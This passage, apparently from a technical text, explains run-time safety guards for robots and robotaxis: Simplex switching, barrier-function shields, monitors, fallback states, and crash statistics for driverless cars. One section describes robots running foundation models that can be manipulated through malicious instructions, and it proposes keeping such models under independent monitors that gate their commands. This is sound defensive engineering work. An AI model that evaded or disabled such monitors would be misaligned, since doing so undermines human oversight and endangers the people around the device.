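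Even with perfect perception and a generous model of people, the guarantee holds only if the device starts inside the safe set. Engineers can check this when a robot leaves its depot. But every newly detected person adds a new h, which may already be negative. When that happens, some filters steer the device back towards the safe set. Wabersich and colleagues prove that theirs does so for the systems they model, but the return is gradual, and a collision may happen before the device gets back.

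When a person appears too close for the car to stop, engineers can still prove a weaker guarantee that limits the speed at impact. If she appears at distance d, the square of that speed is v² − 2a(d − vτ). At three metres, a car travelling at 8 metres per second hits her at 7.6, while a car travelling at 5 hits her at 3.2. Limiting the impact speed would not prevent the collision, but it could mean she is bruised rather than killed, and a regulator could check the limit against the speeds in the car's log.

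## Guarding a complex controller while it runs

Engineers can rarely prove that the software planning a robotaxi's path through traffic is safe, and the software changes often. They can still limit its effects with a run-time guard, a simple, checked component that watches the complex controller and overrides it when needed. One kind of guard, the safety filter, corrects the planner's commands, while another takes over completely.

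In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor repeatedly ordered the student by radio to recover. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* uses the case to introduce run-time guards. The complex controller here was the human pilot, and Auto GCAS could act without determining why the pilot had stopped flying because it only had to calculate whether the aircraft could still clear the ground.

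### A simple controller in reserve

The standard design for a guard that takes over is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has four parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified;
- a safe controller, which is slower or clumsier but simple enough to verify;
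- a monitor, which tracks the state of the device;
- switching logic, which determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes.

Engineers verify everything except the complex controller. All they need to know about that controller is the limits of its commands, such as the maximum acceleration it can request. A developer can therefore replace the neural network in a delivery drone without repeating the safety proof, as long as the new network has the same limits.

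### When to hand over

The safe controller can only help if it takes over early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the safe controller, starting from that state, always keeps the device in recoverable states. If a car is approaching a stationary person and its safe controller brakes fully, the recoverable states are those in which the car can still stop in time.

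The switch has to happen before the car reaches the edge of this set, because the monitor only checks at intervals of Δ. *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), switches unless the device would remain recoverable for the next 2Δ, whatever the complex controller does.

A look-ahead of one interval, Δ, would not be enough. If a check finds that the car will remain recoverable for exactly Δ, it leaves the complex controller in charge. By the next check, the car may be about to become unrecoverable, leaving the safe controller no time to act. With a look-ahead of 2Δ, the previous check has already established that the car will stay recoverable for one more interval, which gives the safe controller time to take over.

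The worst thing the complex controller can do in that time is accelerate as hard as possible, at a rate b. The car then covers 2Δv + 2bΔ² metres and reaches the speed v′ = v + 2Δb, from which it still has to stop. The complex controller may therefore keep control only while

d ≥ 2Δv + 2bΔ² + v′τ + v′²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the person, τ the delay of the brakes and a the deceleration. At 8 metres per second, with τ = 0.3 seconds, a = 5 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 8.8 metres to stop. The guard has to act earlier:

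| Time between checks (s) | Distance at which the guard takes over (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 22.0 |

A slow monitor is still safe, but it makes the car brake for people it could easily have avoided.

The switching logic also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back as soon as the danger had passed, control might switch back and forth several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a waiting time so that the device can settle first. Desai and colleagues return control only when the device is in a state from which it would stay recoverable for another 2Δ, whatever command it received. For a drone's battery, they set the thresholds for taking and returning control far apart. The guard lands the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and returns control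 only when the battery is at least 85% full.

On one test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the complex controller alone, but it could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with the guard switching between them. Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 kilometres. The safe controller stepped in 109 times to avert a possible failure, and the complex controller flew more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, each time because the computer had not run the safe controller soon enough, even though the logic had switched correctly. The proof depends on the safe controller running at least once in every interval, which an ordinary operating system does not ensure. The researchers expect that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes.

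An operating system crash could also stop the guard. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the switching logic run in every control cycle. This is a good reason to run them on a separate computer.

### Switching or correcting each command

An alternative to switching is *shielding*, in which a shield checks every command from the complex controller and blocks or changes any that would make the device unsafe. A filter based on a barrier function is a shield that makes the smallest change needed to keep the device safe. In the example above, a Simplex guard that checks ten times a second does not override the planner until the person is 11.2 metres away, and then it brakes fully. The cautious filter from the previous section starts braking gently at 16.8 metres.

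A shield usually interferes less with the task than a Simplex guard does, but it has to find an acceptable command each time, and sometimes none exists. A Simplex guard only has to choose between two commands. Researchers disagree about which is smoother. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* associates *chatter*, or rapid jumps between commands, with switching, and recommends filters to reduce it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the drawbacks of filters and prefers Simplex for devices with little computing power. Which is smoother probably depends on the device and on how carefully engineers tune the guard.

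Both methods require the set of recoverable states, which may be impossible to calculate in full for a complicated device. The guard can instead simulate a backup manoeuvre, as Kim and colleagues' filter for hidden obstacles does. The guard accepts the command if the manoeuvre avoids every forbidden state and ends somewhere the device can safely stay, such as at rest by the kerb. The planner that proposes backup manoeuvres does not have to be verified either. If it fails to find a new one, the device follows the last manoeuvre that passed the check.

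*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining the two methods. A shield would correct individual bad commands, and the device would switch to the safe controller if an assumption behind the shield failed.

### What a monitor can check

The most direct check measures the distance to the edge of the safe set. It is precise, but errors in the measurements or the model of the device can make it wrong, so engineers add other checks.

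A monitor can check for *unfamiliar inputs*, meaning sensor data unlike the data used to train the network. A common method scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm above a threshold. If the threshold lets 99% of ordinary images pass, a camera that takes ten images a second will cause about 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several unusual images in a row reduces this number but delays the response. The scores also don't reliably predict the detector's mistakes. A strange billboard that the detector handles well may trigger the alarm, while a pedestrian in dark clothing on an ordinary street may not, even if the detector misses her. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat such scores as a reason for caution, not as a safety guarantee. They want perception software to report "unknown" when its output is uncertain, so that the guard can tighten its limits or take over.

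Comparing sensors can reveal faults that no single sensor shows. If the lidar measures an object nine metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty road, at least one is wrong, and a cautious guard acts as if the object is there. A guard can also cause harm when its own sensors fail. If an F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added tests for missing signals and implausible values. The system does not act if a part it depends on has failed, which prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without its protection.

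Finally, a monitor can check the assumptions behind a proof. If the proof assumes a limit on how many measurements a sensor loses, the monitor can count the losses. If the car brakes more weakly than the proof assumes, the guard has to act earlier. But the monitor can detect how slippery the road is only when the car brakes or turns, and counting lost measurements can't reveal a person whom every sensor missed.

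### Testing a learned certificate during operation

Since verifying a learned barrier function for every state may take too long, Henzinger and colleagues check only the states the device could soon reach, while it runs. At each step, their monitor uses the known limits on the commands to calculate a region containing every position and speed the device could reach over the next few seconds. A verifier checks the barrier conditions in that region. If a check fails, the device can switch to a backup.

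This calculation takes time too. If the device needs h seconds to carry out its emergency response and the monitor observes every ε seconds, the monitor has to check the next h + 2ε seconds and finish that check within ε seconds. The reasoning is similar to that behind the 2Δ rule, because the device keeps moving while the computer works.

The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state dimensions and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Conventional verification proved the two smallest networks correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It found a fault in the largest, which had 16 layers of 16 neurons, and timed out after two hours on one with eight layers. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. With the largest network, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking four seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds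 ahead.

A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, though it may not go there. The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, but the reported times are averages. Checks take longer near the edge of the safe set, where a delay is most dangerous.

The method needs a correct model of the satellite's motion. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies only on the device's observed behavior, without a model. Its barrier function B uses the opposite sign convention from h. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, a device that starts at B = 0.1 stays safe with a probability of at least 0.9.

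Random disturbances make B rise sometimes even if the certificate is valid, so a single rise proves nothing. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate would cause 20 false alarms on average if the monitor repeated it at each of 400 steps. Cao and colleagues avoid this with a method based on betting. The monitor starts with a stake M of 1 and bets at each step that B will rise:

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 + λ(t) × [B(t+1) − B(t)])

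It sets the size of the bet, λ, before the next value arrives, and increases λ if B has recently been rising. A cap on λ keeps M from becoming negative. For example, with λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the stake by 1.1, and a fall from 0.12 to 0.09 multiplies it by 0.85.

If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair at best, so the stake is unlikely to grow much. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor can therefore check at every step, raise an alarm when M reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm during the whole run. In a simulation with a valid certificate, Cao and colleagues ran 1,000 trials from each of 1,000 starting states. For the worst starting state, 0.9% of the trials caused a false alarm.

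They also tested the monitor on π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a bottle on a rack. In some runs they introduced a fault by rotating the arm's commands, making it ignore small commands or pushing its hand. To catch faults sooner, they lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. The table shows the 180 runs with a fault.

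| | No guard | Arm stops at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm left the permitted area | 83 | 19 |
| Arm completed the task | 12 | 10 |

In many of the remaining failures, the arm left the area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. The theorem limits false alarms but not missed or late alarms. It also applies to each run separately, so a robot that does 100 runs a day at α = 5% could cause five false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would delay the real alarms further.

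### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Models like π0.5 are attractive because they let one robot do many tasks that nobody programmed individually. They are *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. People can manipulate robots that run on these models by giving the robots misleading or malicious instructions.

Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers should keep the model outside the *trusted core*, the components that must work correctly for the safety argument to hold. These models are too large to verify as a whole, and their output can vary from run to run. Nobody can write down the correct behaviour for every possible instruction, so it is also unclear what a proof should show. They therefore separate capability from authority, so that the model may propose any action but its commands reach the motors only while independent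 checks succeed.

They organise these checks in what they call an assurance stack. The model's interpretation of the scene goes into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, which other software can examine. Testing shows the conditions under which the robot fails and provides thresholds for the monitor. Verification covers the parts with a precise specification, such as the rules for safe distances. At the bottom of the stack, a Simplex guard applies the results while the robot works. The proposal is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that its weakest point is the model's list of objects. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, all later reasoning may be correct given the list but still fail to account for her.

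Researchers have put simpler guards on real robot arms. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five imaginary ellipsoids and places a sixth around an object the arm should not touch. A barrier filter keeps the five away from the sixth and takes about two milliseconds per command. A vision-language model names the hazard at the start, and the software tracks it on camera. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, use depth cameras to map all occupied space and calculate a barrier function that is zero at every surface and positive in the free space between them. Their filter protects the whole arm and any object it is holding.

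| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, real arm: runs in which it touched the hazard | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Agarwal, simulation with moving and stationary hazards: runs with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation: runs with a collision | 76.9% | 8.8% |

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka arm among moving obstacles and people who got in its way. The improvements are large for filters that need no retraining of the model. But three contacts in 16 runs are consistent with a true contact rate anywhere from 4% to 46%. In Agarwal's simulations, the arm finished its task without a collision in only half of the runs. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, and if the filter finds no safe command, it carries out the original one, so Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a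 guarantee. Wilkinson and colleagues claim a guarantee, provided the cameras never underestimate the size of an obstacle.

### Shared blind spots and false alarms

That condition is hard to meet, because a guard often relies on the same perception as the controller it monitors. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high on two tasks when the filters worked from images instead of the obstacles' exact positions.

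Separate sensors help most when they fail in different situations. Suppose the planner's detector misses one pedestrian in 100, and so does the guard's. If the misses are unrelated, both detectors miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the guard also misses half of the people the planner misses, for example because both cameras struggle with dark clothing at night, both miss one in 200. That rate is fifty times as high, and the failures are concentrated among people wearing dark clothing at night. Radar or lidar can reduce the overlap.

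A more sensitive guard raises more false alarms. Suppose a car's monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. The car then stops needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make more than 1,000 needless stops a day, some of them in front of other traffic or an ambulance.

False alarms can also lead users to switch the protection off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then set the system to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. For lift doors the priorities are reversed, since a needless reopening wastes a few seconds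 and a missed person may be injured. Pedestrians near a robotaxi would probably also prefer needless stops to missed people, but those stops mostly affect the passengers and the company, and the company chooses the threshold.

### Devices that cannot simply stop

A guard needs a *fallback state*, one in which the device can safely remain. A delivery robot can usually stand still on the pavement. A car can also stop, but not safely on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle at a safe height, which works only until the fuel runs out.

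Safe fallbacks are harder to design for medical devices. If a guard switches off a ventilator, a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes. A fixed breathing rhythm and an alarm for the nurse are a better fallback, but no single setting is safe for everyone, because the pressure that suits one patient can injure another's lungs. An insulin pump can pause when its glucose sensor seems unreliable. This protects against an overdose for a while, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who goes many hours without insulin can become dangerously ill. A proof that such a fallback is safe therefore has to set a time limit and assume that somebody responds before it expires.

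Fallbacks can also conflict. One guard may make a drone climb to avoid the ground while another makes it descend to avoid an aircraft. One design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, but may break a less important limit, such as the border of a no-fly zone. A single guard that accounts for all the dangers together can often find a better manoeuvre, but it needs more resources and is harder to verify.

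### The remote human as part of the guard

When an automatic guard has stopped a robotaxi, a person in a control room often helps decide what happens next. People are good at recognising odd situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but they are too slow for emergencies, which the car has to handle itself. If the video link and the person's reaction together take two seconds, a car at 8 metres per second travels 16 metres, almost twice its stopping distance.

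The person mainly influences when the car may continue. In a Simplex system, the complex controller regains control only after the switching logic has confirmed that the device is in a suitable state. If a remote assistant's answer replaces this check, the guarantee depends on someone who sees the street through a camera, may have little time, and can be wrong. One assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. Zheng and colleagues want operators to see which assumption failed and why the guard intervened. The guard should also stay active after the person answers, so that a mistaken "go" cannot make the car drive into someone its sensors detect. A guard that only prevents collisions would still let the car break a traffic rule if the assistant told it to go.

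## What tests and road miles can establish

Engineers have to use tests, simulations and recorded driving to estimate how often a detector misses a pedestrian or a remote assistant gives a wrong answer, because a proof cannot establish those rates. The worst failures are rare, so engineers often have to draw conclusions from records in which nothing went wrong.

### Learning from failures that did not happen

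A detector that finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 would pass this test about three times in four.

If the miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the engineer can rule out every p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The boundary is at

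(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. For the detector, the bound is one miss in 1,000.

The best-known application to cars is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

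Each death raises the requirement, because the bound grows with the number of events:

| Deaths observed | Upper bound on the rate after n miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

Smaller differences in safety take many more miles to demonstrate. If automated cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

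The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that failures are independent, but cars that run the same software can all fail at once. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A hundred million miles driven with working traffic lights would have provided little evidence of how the cars would behave during that power cut.

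### Making rare events common in a simulator

No developer can drive billions of miles before launch, so most also run simulations, but plain simulation is slow too. Estimating a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing about 96 failures. If the car hits someone once in a million simulated passes along a street, that takes about 96 million passes.

*Importance sampling* makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for it. Suppose a collision happens only if a child runs out, which occurs in one pass in 10,000, and the road is also slippery, which occurs in one pass in 100. The engineer simulates each condition in half of the runs, so a quarter of the runs end in a collision. Each collision then counts only as much as the change in probability allows:

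(1/10,000 ÷ 1/2) × (1/100 ÷ 1/2) = 0.000004

A quarter of this is one in a million, the correct answer, and about 290 runs give the same precision as 96 million.

*Splitting* is useful when nobody knows in advance which conditions are dangerous. The engineer saves the simulated runs that come closest to a collision, restarts many copies of each from its closest point with fresh random events, and repeats the process. If one run in 100 comes within three metres of a person, one in 100 of those comes within one metre, and one in 100 of those ends in contact, the collision rate is again one in a million. The engineer can measure closeness by the margin by which a run satisfies a temporal logic formula.

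Both methods reduce the error from too few runs, but not the error in the simulator. If children run out in one pass in 1,000 near a school, the true collision rate there is ten times the estimate, no matter how many runs the engineer adds. The simulated camera images may also be easier for the detector than real ones.

Koopman and Wagner describe a hypothetical developer who simulates 10 billion miles, based on 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in those data. If there are 1,000 different events of this kind, about 370 will be missing from the simulator. On average, one of the missing events would happen about every 270,000 miles. If just one in 100 of these occurrences killed someone, the death rate would be more than three times the human average, and the simulation would not have included any of those deaths.

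Developers can also reconstruct real crashes and simulate how their software would have driven. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but it does not test for mistakes that only software makes. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of failures by automated vehicles occur in situations that are routine for people. A collection of human crashes is also unlikely to include a case like the one in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path.

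### What Waymo's miles show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes its crash counts next to an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below follow from its published percentages.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
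|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's counts include crashes that were other people's fault. Chance cannot explain differences this large. With three serious crashes observed, the 95% interval for the underlying number extends only to about nine, far below the 58 estimated for human drivers. If the comparison is misleading, the reason must be how Waymo counts crashes or how it estimates the human figure.

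The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked the record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal government between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. They identified 64 such crashes among driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. The rate was 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

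No other American robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for this calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crashes that companies report. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often any of them crashes per mile.

### Which human drivers?

The human baseline is an estimate too, and it can change the result considerably. Waymo starts from police records, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

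Location matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, mainly because their figure covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because its cars drive mostly in the dense centre. But even with the lower baseline, Waymo's cars have about half the human rate, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by the company's own count.

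*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash rates per mile can be validly compared only if the roads and conditions also match. Liu objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving motorways out of the human figures partly answers this objection. But nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and nobody publishes the human mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this difference.

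Robotaxis also travel empty much of the time. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, would expect a robotaxi to cause a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi, simply because it carries a third as many people. Empty travel makes injury comparisons look better than the driving alone would justify, although having fewer people in the car does prevent injuries. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the Waymo car, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

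The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis improve on current traffic. A sober, attentive driver might be a better comparison for judging whether the cars drive as well as they should, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as a stricter baseline. Bodily injury claims were still 90% lower for Waymo's cars.

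In New York, robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers. A report by a Hunter College research programme and the advocacy group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire vehicles, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*. Long Branch Mike, in *Robotaxi NYC safety case doesn't hold up*, quotes the report's estimate that these drivers are about 14 times safer than the city's average driver. Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the report's conclusion about Waymo is wrong.

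The report asks a good question, but its answer is weak. It compares Waymo's cars in other cities with for-hire cars in New York, where the streets are different. Serious crashes are also so rare that a ratio of 1.5 may be due to chance. If Waymo had three serious crashes, its true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times as high. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author, told Gothamist that safety claims for robotaxis have little support because the cars "just haven't driven enough". The shortage of miles also undermines her report's claim that they are more dangerous.

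### Whether the record supports a claim about deaths

Waymo states that it has not yet driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes alone, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if no one dies in those miles. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either.

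Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and told Zipper that Waymo did worse than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. This comparison is flawed because it counts every fatal crash involving one of Waymo's cars against the company, while the national figure counts each death only once, however many cars were involved. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, and Waymo was involved in two. The 95% interval around two events includes rates from less than a tenth of the human rate to two and a half times that rate.

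Supporters rely on serious injuries instead. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's serious-injury rate at about a tenth of the human rate. Cars that cause so few serious injuries would probably not kill more people than human drivers do. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ for robotaxis. Liu suspects that their passengers wear seat belts less often, and in the IIHS study at least one person was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied cars. The serious-injury data therefore make a lower death rate likely but don't measure it. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

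### A new release and an old record

The fleet's record combines many versions of the software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad release could make the cars more dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that it tests every major update and that splitting up the miles would weaken the statistics. How much depends on the outcome being measured. The fleet's total rose from about 220 million miles in March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) to 271.3 million in June, or roughly 4 million miles a week. Over a week's miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo about three, so a release as dangerous as the average human driver would soon show up. A release that doubled Waymo's own injury rate might take a month or more to detect. For deaths, even if one version had none, it would need more than a year to reach 275 million miles, and by then the company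 would have replaced it.

This kind of monitoring requires prompt, usable data. Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicates from 1,692 federal records and read the remaining crash descriptions by hand, and they consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises the federal system for not requiring companies to report mileage. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also wants companies to disclose how much remote staff help the cars. The crash record covers the cars and their remote staff together, so a company could change the risk by cutting remote staff, without changing the software.

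### A bound on the error from 99 examples

Crash statistics come too late for a controller that has to decide now whether to brake. It needs a limit on how wrong the measured distance to a person could be. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides such a limit for any detector, whatever its internal structure and whatever shape the distribution of its errors has. For a car, it could work like this:

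1. The engineer collects 99 encounters with pedestrians that played no part in training and measures the true distances independently.
2. For each encounter, the engineer calculates a score, here the number of metres by which the detector overestimated the distance. A missed person gets an infinite score.
3. The engineer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, for example 0.8 metres.
4. In use, the car subtracts 0.8 metres from every measured distance.

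The true distance in the next encounter then has a 90% probability of being at least the corrected distance. This follows if the next encounter's score and the other 99 are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it exceeds 0.8 metres only if its rank is 91 or higher, which has a probability of 10%.

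The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration data. With 99 scores, about 6% of such sets produce a threshold that covers less than 85% of encounters. More data narrows this spread. Stricter guarantees also need more data. For example, a finite bound with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 scores.

Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such bounds into the interface between perception and control. In the earlier example, a car at 8 metres per second needed 8.8 metres to stop, so it would now have to start braking at a measured distance of 9.6 metres. A single bound for all situations can be larger than necessary in some of them, because a detector may be wrong by two metres at long range but by only 20 centimetres close up. Zheng and colleagues cite recent work that lets the bound depend on the state of the device.

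A controller also uses many images in each encounter. If a bound holds for 90% of images and the errors are independent, it holds for all of 20 successive images only 12% of the time. The score should therefore be the worst error in a whole encounter. Anushri Dixit, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues took this approach in *Perceive with Confidence*, a robot experiment first published in 2024. They calibrated an existing detector by measuring how much its boxes around obstacles had to grow to contain the real objects, using the worst case over many viewpoints in each room. A four-legged robot then walked through unfamiliar rooms, and it had fewer collisions when it used the enlarged boxes than when it used the original ones. The obstacles stood still, so the result does not extend to pedestrians.

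### When the streets change

The 90% guarantee requires the next encounter to resemble the calibration encounters. If the 99 examples come from dry days, the guarantee does not apply in the rain. If the errors are normally distributed around zero and rain doubles their spread, coverage falls to 74%. If one encounter in five happens in conditions where the bound always fails, and coverage stays at 90% in the other four, overall coverage falls to 72%.

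The controller can cause a distribution shift. When the new bound makes the car brake earlier, the car encounters people at different distances and speeds than it did during calibration. *Perceive with Confidence* avoids this by covering all the viewpoints the robot might choose, but nobody can list all the ways pedestrians may react to a car.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another remedy in 2021. The device raises its threshold after each error that exceeds it and lowers it slightly after each success. Over a long run, the share of failures approaches the target even if the data are not exchangeable. But the device needs the true distance after each encounter, and the people it meets just after the weather changes bear the failures that cause the threshold to adjust.

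### The people an average can hide

Suppose wheelchair users make up 2% of a robot's encounters and its detector never recognises them. Their scores are infinite, but the 90th smallest of 99 scores is usually still an ordinary number. The bound can hold for 91.8% of everyone else and for none of the wheelchair users, and the overall coverage is

0.98 × 91.8% + 0.02 × 0% = 90%

The guarantee holds overall but gives the wheelchair users no useful assurance. Raising the overall coverage target to 99% would only partly help, because the bound could still fail for half of them.

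Crash statistics have the same weakness. In the IIHS study, the overall rate was clearly lower than the human drivers' rate, but the rate for cyclists was based on only three crashes. It was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. On that evidence alone, the cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers. Waymo's larger record now supports a lower injury rate for cyclists as a whole, but it does not separate out children or people who use wheelchairs.

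*Group-conditional coverage* requires the bound to hold for each group separately. The engineer uses each group's scores to calibrate a threshold for that group. If wheelchair users make up 2% of encounters, collecting 99 scores from them takes about 4,950 encounters. The device also has to select the right threshold for each encounter. If it cannot reliably recognise a wheelchair, it has to use the largest threshold for everybody and will often brake earlier than necessary.

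For rare failures in small groups the cost rises quickly. Suppose a city wants to know, with 95% confidence, that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 people in a group that makes up one in 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the detector has to report 3,000 members of the group without a miss. In ordinary operation this takes

3,000 × 1,000 = 3 million encounters

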